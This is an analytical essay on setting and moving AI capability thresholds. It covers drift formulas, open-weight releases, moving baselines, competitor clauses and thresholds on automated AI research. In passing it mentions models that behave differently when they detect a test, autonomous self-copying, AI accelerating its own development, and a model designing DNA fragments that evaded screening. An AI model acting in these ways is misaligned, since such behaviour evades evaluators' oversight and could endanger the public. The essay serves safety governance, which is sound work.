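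A technician can also easily undo an instrument's drift by resetting it, whereas a fishery manager can reduce fishing but cannot cool the ocean. Szuwalski and colleagues see a reason to keep the old target if the ocean might recover, and preserve the stock until it does. If it won't recover, the old target may be out of reach, and managers could impose a rebuilding plan that cannot succeed. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, and extinct species don't come back, so a boundary is of little use if people get the warning only after the damage.

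The cause of the drift affects whether a limit can safely move with it. A reactor operator gains nothing when an instrument drifts, and the NRC thought that having to report excessive drift gave operators some incentive to reduce it. Engineers can therefore adjust the allowance to the measured drift without rewarding anyone for causing it. By contrast, a fleet that has overfished benefits if managers blame the ocean for the smaller stock and lower the target. The people whom the carbon dioxide boundary is meant to restrain cause nearly all of the rise in carbon dioxide, so a boundary that rose with it would not restrain them. AI developers are more like the fishing fleet than the reactor operator, because they cause part of the drift and can profit from a looser limit.

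## When should a threshold follow the moving edge, and when should it be fixed ahead of it?

A threshold can follow the moving edge if the developer can keep retesting the model and quickly add safeguards or withdraw it. If nobody can take the model back, as when a developer publishes the weights, the developer should fix the threshold in advance at the lowest point the edge will reach while attackers still have a use for the model. In an example with invented numbers, where a score of 10 is dangerous, a developer who tests monthly can release models that score up to about 8.8. For published weights, the limit is about 6.2 if later gains level off, and if they don't, no score is low enough for release.

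### Four policies and the case for each

The simplest policy is to fix the threshold at today's edge. Laws based on training compute do roughly this. So would the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose for capability tests, though companies could be stricter. Outsiders can check a fixed number and use it to compare companies, which they cannot do now. For example, OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's critical level describe roughly the same harm, but a model could reach the first without reaching the second. This is because OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. A fixed number is also hard to loosen without anyone noticing.

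But a fixed limit becomes looser as methods improve, even if it uses a better measure than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this is much better than counting compute, because much of the progress in AI comes from using compute more efficiently.

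However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage after the main training run in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a change in perplexity, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over that period, so a cap on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models. A cap would also give developers more reason to work on the later stages of training, which could make capabilities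 at a given perplexity rise faster.

Under the second policy, developers test repeatedly and move the threshold with the edge, as Google DeepMind's framework allows. This restricts the fewest harmless models. Developers also only need to forecast as far as the next test, when they can correct any mistake in the previous forecast.

The third policy is to fix the threshold where the edge will be at the end of the model's life, much as astronomers look for orbits that stay habitable throughout a chosen period. The developer decides only once, so the policy works even when no later action is possible. The European code of practice is similar in that it requires signatories to allow for improvements after the assessment. The drawbacks are that some models are restricted even though they would have been harmless for years, and that the developer needs a much longer forecast.

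The fourth policy uses a pair of thresholds, an early one for closer examination and a later one for mandatory safeguards, so that the more demanding response requires stronger evidence. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes detecting danger earlier by measuring a standard list of precursory capabilities, the components of a dangerous capability. For a network attack, these might include exploiting a known flaw and moving from one machine to the next. The list would replace today's capability thresholds, which critics find too vague. For instance, people could reasonably disagree about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The list could also serve as the early threshold in a pair.

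### A formula for the trigger level

We can compare these policies by working out how far below the danger line a developer has to act. Suppose testers get as much out of a model as attackers could on the same day, and attackers' results improve afterwards by r points per month. Let D be the danger line on the test's scale. The developer tests every I months and needs L months to put safeguards in place.

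If a model passes today, the developer tests it again after I months, and any safeguards take effect L months after that. By then attackers can get r(I + L) more points out of the model. With perfect measurements, the developer would therefore have to act today on any model that scores above D − r(I + L).

Measurements are not perfect, so the developer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the model will cross the danger line before new safeguards could take effect. Let c<sub>false</sub> be the cost of restricting a harmless model and c<sub>miss</sub> the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × c<sub>false</sub> and waiting costs p × c<sub>miss</sub>. Acting is cheaper when

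p > c<sub>false</sub> / (c<sub>false</sub> + c<sub>miss</sub>)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also derives the standard of evidence from the decision that the evidence will inform.

Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. Let z be the number of standard deviations above the average that leaves exactly the accepted probability in the upper tail. For 5%, z is 1.645. The trigger level is then

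T = D − r(I + L) − z × s

The term r(I + L) is the drift allowance, and z × s allows for measurement error. The rule has the same form as the one for reactor instruments. It assumes that the developer had no strong opinion about the model's ability before the test. If attackers are already ahead of the testers, the developer must subtract that gap too.

### Reversible and irreversible releases

This example uses invented values. The danger line is at 10 points, the drift is 0.3 points a month, the measurement error is 0.5 points, and the costs are in the ratio 1 to 19. The allowance for measurement error is therefore 1.645 × 0.5, or about 0.8 points, in every case.

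| Situation | Months to cover | Drift allowance (points) | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months, one month to respond | 7 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Monthly tests, one week to respond | 1.25 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| Published weights, steady drift | 36 | 10.8 | None |
| Published weights, gains halve each year | 36 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Published weights, gains stop at 3 points | 36 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

Fixing the threshold at today's edge would set the trigger level at 10. A model scoring 9.9 would pass, and attackers could get it across the danger line about ten days later. This policy is safe only if there is almost no drift or the developer can respond almost at once.

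Testing every month instead of every six months, and responding in a week, raises the trigger level from 7.1 to 8.8. The developer can then release models between those two levels without extra safeguards. These models are no weaker than before, but they could remain dangerous for less time before the developer acted.

Further tests don't help once the developer has published the weights, so the allowance has to cover the whole period in which attackers might use the model, which here is 36 months. With a steady drift, the allowance comes to 10.8 points. That is more than the danger line, so even a model that scores zero fails. The developer can publish the weights only if it has good evidence that gains will slow or stop, and that evidence is weakest for hacking.

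Publishing the weights also lowers the danger line. Anterola and colleagues point out that users can then copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automatic tools. If the danger line for open weights were 9 instead of 10, the last row of the table would give 5.2.

A release can be hard to reverse for other reasons. If hospitals depend on a model, the developer might need six months to withdraw it without doing harm, which lowers the trigger level to 5.6 when tests are six months apart. If someone steals a closed model's weights, its release becomes as irreversible as an open model's, so a developer that relies on frequent testing has to guard the weights well. Withdrawing a model also doesn't erase what users have learned from it, such as how to produce a toxin. For dangers of that kind, a short period above the danger line may do most of the damage, so frequent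 tests justify a smaller rise in the threshold than the table gives.

If a developer wants to publish a model's weights but doesn't know whether the gains will level off, it can offer the model on its own servers first. It could then retest the model for a year to measure the drift rate and perhaps see signs of a plateau. It could still publish the weights after that, but it cannot go back to restricting access once they are published.

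### Setting a pair of thresholds

The same formula gives both thresholds of a pair, because closer examination is much cheaper than mandatory safeguards. Suppose needlessly examining a harmless model costs only 1/99 as much as failing to examine a dangerous one. The developer should then examine any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, and z is 2.33. Suppose also that an examination takes two months. With tests every six months and a month to add safeguards, the early threshold has to cover nine months:

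T<sub>early</sub> = 10 − 0.3 × 9 − 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 6.1

The threshold for mandatory safeguards stays at 7.1, and the threshold for a closer examination is one point lower, at 6.1. A model that scores 6.5 is therefore examined but not restricted. Of the one-point gap, 0.6 points allow for the time the examination takes, and the other 0.4 reflect that an examination costs less than safeguards.

A pair of thresholds is most useful when the first test is imprecise. If that test's error were 2 points instead of 0.5, the threshold for mandatory safeguards would have to be 4.6. Suppose a model scores 6 on the imprecise test, and a careful examination then reduces the error to 0.5 points and gives the same score. The threshold is now 7.1, so the model passes. With a single threshold, the developer would have restricted the model. If the first test is already precise and quick, a second threshold adds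 little.

The weakness of using a pair of thresholds is that a model can stay between them for months while the developer looks for reasons to clear it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* lists motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, because people dismiss the first warnings as false alarms, especially close to a deadline, and may design new tests to justify the dismissal. A time limit would help. If the developer has not shown within two months that the model is below the later threshold, the safeguards should apply anyway.

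### What if nobody knows the drift rate?

The least well-supported number in the formula is r, because researchers have hardly measured how quickly people get more out of a model after its release. An error in r shifts the trigger level in proportion to the time the developer has to cover. If the true drift is 0.6 points a month instead of 0.3, the trigger level should have been 5.0 instead of 7.1 for tests every six months, and 8.4 instead of 8.8 for monthly tests.

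A developer can allow for this uncertainty in advance. If its estimate of r has a standard deviation of σ<sub>r</sub>, and the errors are independent, the combined error is

√(s² + (I + L)² × σ<sub>r</sub>²)

If the uncertainty about the drift, σ<sub>r</sub>, is 0.15 points a month, the trigger level falls from 7.1 to 6.0 for tests every six months, but by only about 0.05 for monthly tests. This uncertainty is therefore a reason to test more often if the model can be withdrawn. If the model can't be withdrawn, it is a reason to set the threshold lower still, because it grows to 5.4 points over 36 months.

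The drift may also come in jumps. Suppose that, the day after a test, someone publishes a tool that adds two points to every model's score. A model that had just passed a monthly test with 8.7 would be over the danger line immediately, and could stay there for more than a month before safeguards took effect. A model that had just passed a six-monthly test with 7.0 would cross the line after a little over three months, and could stay there for nearly four. Following the edge therefore leaves less margin for a jump but shortens the time a model could spend over the line. Under either schedule, the developer can shorten that time by retesting whenever a major new tool appears.

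### Tests that lag behind the capability

The formula treats errors in both directions as equally likely, but capability tests mostly err low. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* is a mathematical model of this problem. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and takes the highest level that any test has demonstrated as the estimate. The sensitivity of the tests, k, is the rate at which they detect each further point of danger. If the true level is y and k is constant, the probability that the estimate is still at or below some lower level x is

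e<sup>−k(y − x)</sup>

The tests may therefore miss a model that has only just crossed a threshold, but they are more likely to detect models that are further past it. The average underestimate is about 1/k.

In the paper's first simulation, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one point per time step. With weak tests, evaluators notice the crossing 1.5 steps late on average, and in just under 10% of cases they never notice it. With tests four times as sensitive, they notice it after half a step. In another simulation, where evaluators have few tests for levels above 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to 40% with the weaker tests. If the threshold is also in the range with few tests, that chance exceeds 80% with either the weaker or the more sensitive tests.

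A lower threshold helps because more of the tests are above it. In the case with a 40% chance of a miss, moving the threshold from 5 to 4 would cut that chance to about 25%.

We can replace z × s in the trigger formula with an allowance for this kind of error. To keep the probability of an overlooked danger at 5%, the allowance must be ln(20)/k, or about 3/k. The paper's results imply a k of about 2 for the better tests and 0.5 for the weaker ones, which gives allowances of about 1.5 and 6 points.

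| Tests | Trigger level, every six months | Trigger level, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive (k = 2) | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Less sensitive (k = 0.5) | 1.9 | 3.6 |

In this example, good tests run twice a year support a higher threshold than weak tests run every month. A developer that runs the same weak test more often is tracking its own measurements, which may be far from the edge.

These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured k for a real set of tests, which the paper describes as challenging. The paper also assumes that tests never give false positives and that danger has only one dimension. But real tests can lose sensitivity suddenly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions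 contain errors. A developer that estimated the drift from MMLU would have found about two points a year, but only because scores were nearing the test's limit.

Competition can have the same effect. In one of the paper's simulations, developers spend a lot on new tests at first and then cut back as the rewards for quick release grow. The estimates look accurate for a while and then fail just past the threshold, after people have learned to trust them. The paper also warns against building tests only for the level at the threshold. Without tests for lower levels, evaluators can't see how fast models are approaching the threshold or estimate the drift allowance.

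A clean test may be very weak evidence that a dangerous behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model gives dangerous help in one response out of 1,000, which would be unacceptable, or in one out of 2,000, which would be acceptable. By Kaur's formula, a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a well-known safety test, lowers the probability of the unacceptable rate only from 50% to about 44%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 5,900 prompts without a failure. If the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000, and the acceptable rate is still half of it, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

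Testing more skilfully helps much more than adding prompts. Kaur considers a team of attackers who would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If two such attempts fail independently, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 1%. The method has to separate safe from unsafe models, though, because a team that succeeds against 90% of both kinds learns nothing from a failure. Kaur's calculation also assumes that a model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

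### Early triggers and false alarms

When missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a conservative threshold will produce many false alarms. A model that scores exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so 19 out of 20 alarms at that score would be false. The formula puts the threshold there because 19 false alarms do as much harm in total as one missed danger. Alarms at higher scores are more often right. In the example with tests every six months, a model that scores 7.5 has a 21% chance of crossing the danger line before safeguards could take effect.

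A developer that finds this rate of false alarms unacceptable can argue that a missed danger is less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The exact ratio has little effect when the measurements are good. With tests every six months, raising the ratio to 999 lowers the trigger level from 7.1 to 6.4. Testing monthly and responding within a week raises the trigger level by 1.7 points, which is more than twice as large a change. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still agree to test more often. The ratio's effect is this small only if measurement errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than that, a high ratio matters more.

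The harm done by a false alarm, c<sub>false</sub>, also depends on what the developer has to do in response. A more disruptive response raises c<sub>false</sub> and so raises the trigger level. If a pause did as much harm as the danger it prevented, the developer should act only when danger was more likely than not. An early threshold is easier to defend if it triggers something less disruptive, such as extra monitoring, than if it triggers a halt. But a response that is too weak to prevent the harm isn't worth choosing just because it is less disruptive.

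### Pressure to move the threshold

People can loosen a threshold that depends on estimates in several ways without openly changing the rule. Suppose the developer in the example lowers its estimate of the drift from 0.3 to 0.2 points a month and its measurement error from 0.5 to 0.4 points. It also decides that a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 19 times. Each change might seem reasonable, but together they raise the trigger level from 7.1 to 8.1, enough to clear many models that would have failed.

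Exceptions can also loosen a threshold. Anthropic's first policy let the company relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version widened the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They argue that a company relying on such a clause would be tempted to say that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

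In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They describe these limits as "evolving" and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the statement, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless developers agree, before they reach each limit, on what would justify passing it.

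The choice of measure also matters. Ivanov and Kaplan both consider perplexity easy to game. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, so it would pass any limit, but it could be arbitrarily capable. Even honest developers' figures can fail to be comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. OpenAI staff replied that it was not hard to adjust for this. Davidmanheim worries that other companies would first have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

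Combining a moving threshold with a fixed one would give developers much less freedom to set their own trigger levels. Suppose a regulator sets a common maximum trigger level of 8, and each developer calculates its own. A developer that tests every six months has to act at 7.1. One that tests monthly could justify 8.8 by the formula, but still has to act at 8. Some harmless models between 8 and 8.8 would face restrictions. In return, optimistic estimates could never raise the trigger level above a number that outsiders can check. The fixed maximum would need regular review as methods improve.

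It would also help if the company selling the model did not choose all the numbers. A regulator could set the ratio of costs, since the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger. An outside body could estimate the drift by retesting older models. The developer could still make a higher threshold safe by responding faster and testing more often.

### Can any numerical threshold work?

Some critics doubt that developers should rely on capability thresholds at all. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI safety, warns that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them in governance. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues that capping how capable models can be is a fundamentally bad way to slow AI development, because developers who reach the limit would keep finding better algorithms, and capability could leap once the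 limit ended or someone stole the research. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that developers use or make them wait before deploying a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes such a delay, of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. These rules still contain numbers, but nobody has to measure how dangerous a model is to apply them. But a cap on compute allows more capability each year as training becomes more efficient. A delay gives testers more time, though someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

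Another difficulty is that the formula takes the danger line as known. Even for cyberattacks, where the evidence is better than for biological weapons, people disagree widely about how much harm occurs today. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, 30 times the losses reported to the FBI in 2024. If the danger line in the example were uncertain by one point in either direction, the trigger level for tests every six months would fall from 7.1 to 6.1.

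When the evidence is too thin to base a threshold on any test score, as Anterola and colleagues find for biological weapons, a developer can still estimate the probability of danger directly. It could ask experts how likely a model is to enable a novice to build such a weapon, and act if the answer is above 5%. The developer would still be weighing the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late, but outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

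The formula also supports the critics in some cases. If tests are weak, drift is fast or the release is irreversible, the trigger level can fall below zero. The developer then has to rely on safeguards and restricted access, or not release the model.

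## Can a threshold ever be raised without defeating its purpose?

A developer can safely raise a threshold if better defences have made the same capability less dangerous, or if good evidence shows that the old threshold was below the level where danger begins. Companies also argue for leniency when rivals have already released equally dangerous models. Those releases may mean that one company's restraint would achieve little, but they don't reduce the danger.

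### Choosing a baseline

Many thresholds depend on how much danger a model adds compared with a counterfactual baseline, the world the developer chooses for the comparison. OpenAI fixes its baseline for biology at 2021. A model reaches its High level if it gives novices meaningful help to make known biological or chemical weapons, compared with unlimited access to the tools of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date for novel weapons, and a footnote suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks has no date and, according to Anterola and colleagues, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

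Suppose that two out of 100 novice teams could make a dangerous weapon with the tools of 2021, and three could with the best models of 2023. If a developer has to act when a model lets more than four extra teams succeed, it has to act when more than six teams succeed under the 2021 baseline, or more than seven under the 2023 baseline. Using the later baseline raises the threshold once, by one team, and neither threshold changes after that.

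Using a fixed date as the baseline has a drawback, because laboratory equipment improves too. If novices succeed more often today partly because equipment is cheaper, measuring against 2021 overstates the model's effect. A baseline of today's world without generative AI avoids this problem because it includes today's equipment. But that baseline is becoming harder to observe, because testers need a comparison group that uses no AI, and ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers.

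### A baseline that moves with every release

A developer could instead compare each model with the best one already available. In this example, three models come out in turn, and each lets three more teams succeed than the one before.

| Model | Successes per 100 teams | Added since the previous model | Added since 2023 | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
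| C | 12 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

If the baseline moves, no model adds more than four successes, so the developer releases all three without safeguards. After the third release, six times as many teams can make the weapon as in 2021. Under either fixed baseline, the developer would have had to act on Model B. A moving baseline limits only the size of each step, so n releases that each add at most Δ can add as much as nΔ in total.

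GPT-5.5 is an example of how a moving baseline could work. OpenAI released it in April 2026, and it finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced 16 days earlier, finished it in six of ten, according to Anterola and colleagues. GPT-5.5 added nothing compared with the best existing model, but most attackers could not use that model because Anthropic had not made it generally available. OpenAI's cyber threshold does not specify a baseline, and OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards.

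Comparing a model with its predecessor can be a reasonable shortcut if the developer has already judged the predecessor against a fixed standard. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic considered the model weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which it had judged to be below the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic therefore ran only automated tests for biological danger and no trials with people.

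The shortcut carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement, and it works only if the new model is no better in any way that matters. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two measures in the biological tests. Anthropic judged that neither result indicated greater danger, and it attributed one mainly to an automated grader that had wrongly marked Mythos Preview down.

### What rivals have already released

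The best argument for a moving baseline is that attackers can choose among models. If a rival has published the weights of a model as capable as Model B, nine teams in 100 can succeed whatever anyone else does. The developer of Model C can then prevent three successes by restricting it, not ten. In general,

benefit of acting alone = danger with the new model − danger with the best model attackers already have

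If the rival's model is as good as Model C, the restriction has no benefit and still inconveniences legitimate users. Developers call this marginal risk analysis. Anthropic used a related argument when it dropped its promise to pause. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind similarly says it expects its framework to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

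The main reply is that every company can use the same argument. Imagine that only two companies have models as capable as Model C, and that the other available tools let three teams in 100 succeed. Each company would be right that attackers would switch to the other's model if it restricted its own. If both leave their models unrestricted for that reason, 12 teams succeed, compared with three if both restrict them. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem. The marginal argument is therefore a good reason to adopt common rules rather than to relax everybody's thresholds.

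The argument also depends on what attackers can use. A rival's closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards, and the rival can improve those safeguards or withdraw the model. Even an identical second model can add danger. If each company's filters independently stop 90% of attempts, trying both models instead of one raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 19%.

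The baseline should also leave out open models that nobody has published yet. Including them would ignore the months that defenders gain when a company restricts a leading closed model.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

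This clause doesn't move the capability threshold but changes what OpenAI has to do once a model crosses it. A model could still count as High against the fixed baseline of 2021 tools, while the High level required less protection than before. Even without the clause, the baseline for safeguards partly moves, because OpenAI's advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

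The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the clause an escape hatch. The conditions are stricter than that phrase suggests, but OpenAI judges for itself whether the overall risk would increase. The requirement to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's is also weak if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of misuse and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 25% and still meet that requirement. It would also have to argue that the drop hardly changed the overall risk, which would be easier if attackers were already using the rival's model.

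Some of Anthropic's commitments on "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research, depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can. Separately, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay a model.

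None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. It also expects that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell which case applies.

Anthropic has stricter rules for its own use of marginal arguments. If the whole industry's risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument to proceed, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive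 and the officer responsible for the policy is enough.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what competitors offer. This is a sensible way to use a moving baseline because readers can see both comparisons. The developer of Model C would report that the model adds three successes to what a rival's open model already allows, and ten to what novices could do in 2021. The company can use the first figure to judge how much danger it can prevent by acting alone, and governments can use the second to judge how much has built up since 2021.

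### When better defences raise the danger line

Stronger defences are a better reason to raise a threshold, because they reduce the danger itself. Expected harm is N × P × h. Faster security updates lower P, the chance that an attack succeeds, and good backups lower h, the harm from each success. A model then has to be more capable to do the same damage, so the danger line rises.

The trigger level doesn't necessarily rise with it, because attackers may also be getting more out of the model. If the danger line changes over time too, the moving edge is

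M*(t) = D(t) − g(t)

In the earlier cyber example, the edge fell from 20 to 10 in a year. If better defences had raised D from 30 to 36 that year, the edge would still have fallen, but only to 16. The developer could have raised its trigger level only if D had increased by more than 10 points.

Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative calculation of how much AI-assisted defence might reduce the damage from cyberattacks. For a model like Mythos Preview, they estimate that public access adds about $68 billion a year in damage if AI does nothing to help defenders. About 73% of this comes from common attacks such as phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where they think AI-assisted defence is most mature. If defenders used AI to prevent three quarters of the damage from common attacks, the added damage would fall to about $31 billion a year. If they prevented all the damage from common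 attacks, about $18 billion would remain, mostly from more sophisticated break-ins.

Even that remainder is far above the paper's reference point of one billion dollars a year. With perfect defence against common attacks, a developer would still have to cut misuse to about 5.5% of its level under public access to stay below that point, compared with 1.5% without the defence. Such defences could therefore justify access for more vetted customers but not an unprotected public release. The estimate also shows why a developer should look at each kind of attack separately, since a large fall in phishing would not stop a skilled attack on a power grid.

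A developer that wants to raise its threshold should show that the defences are already in use. The existence of a security fix proves little, because a model such as GLM-5.3 can use the fix to build an attack before users receive it. The most direct evidence would come from repeating an attack exercise with the same model, tools and budget against typical targets before and after they install the defence. If the success rate fell from 30% to 10%, and most of the likely victims had installed the defence, the developer would have a good case for raising the threshold.

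The developer should also test whether its model can defeat the defence. Companies that make custom DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In one automated test described in Anthropic's card, Opus 4.8 designed fragments that got past the screening for seven of ten pathogens. Anthropic does not base its threshold decisions on that test and has not yet tried more capable screening systems. Still, screening that a developer's own model can evade would hardly justify raising a biological threshold.

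A defence may block only one of several routes to the same goal. If an attacker can try two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Blocking one of them completely lowers that chance only to 20%. But if every attack must pass through a stage that can be completed in only one way, halving the chance of success at that stage halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

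The level at which a capability becomes dangerous can also fall again. Anterola and colleagues argue that physical work and hands-on skill still limit what AI can contribute to a biological attack, but that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening those barriers. A developer that raises a threshold because of a defence should therefore name the defence and lower the threshold if the defence stops working. OpenAI's framework allows biology thresholds to be tied to defences in this way. It bases the Critical level partly on there being "few available societal safeguards", so better safeguards would be a reason to reconsider where the level lies.

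### Did Anthropic raise its novel-weapons threshold or correct it?

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for models that help people develop new chemical and biological weapons. A month earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic had conceded that on "a very literal reading", "many models already" gave the significant help that the threshold described. It said this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the wording.

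| Part of the threshold | Old wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Raises it |
| Who gets the help | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Lowers it |
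| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Makes it harder to move |

Anthropic describes the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. It believes its earlier arguments that particular models were below the threshold would work equally well under the new wording. If so, no model changed status, and the company corrected a badly written threshold without moving the one it applied in practice. It also announced the problem before making the change and published both versions side by side. The release of Opus 4.8 two days later does not seem to have depended on the new wording, because Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

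But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written. Read literally, the old wording put Opus 4.7 and many other models above the threshold, and the new wording puts them below it, so Anthropic raised the threshold in the published text. It offered no new evidence that such help was less dangerous than it had thought. For models above the threshold, Anthropic plans protections for more kinds of use and recommends security that would stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic probably did correct the wording to match its intention, but nobody outside the company can check what it intended.

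The new wording is clearer but still takes a lot of judgement to apply. Anthropic later concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably fell short, but objects that the conclusion depends too much on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of this conclusion, although it gave other organisations an early version of the model to assess for different risks.

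The reviewers also suspect that one of the automated tests, which involves designing RNA sequences, understated what the model could do. The model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50, and they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. Weak elicitation could therefore keep a model below a well-worded threshold.

An older change shows a better way to raise a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that those abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not need such strong protection. It acknowledged that it was raising the threshold and explained why. In case it was wrong, it kept the old level as a checkpoint at which it would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner.

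### Thresholds on the speed of AI research

For automated AI research, developers set thresholds on what a model can do and on how fast AI is improving compared with a normal rate of progress. If AI systems greatly speed up their own development, every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner, and people would have less time to prepare.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed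 if that increase comes in a single year.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress. An earlier version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic clarified it in April 2026.

OpenAI requires a larger speed-up. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do AI research better than any human scientist, or if it produces an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

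The essay that criticises OpenAI's red line argues that this is too late. It takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that AI would have made about three years' worth of progress before the threshold triggered. Six months at five times the normal speed comes to two and a half years' worth, and the period when progress was still accelerating would add more. The estimate assumes that progress stops accelerating at fivefold speed, which the essay describes as optimistic. It argues that the alternative test, a superhuman researcher, would be of little use because it would also come too late.

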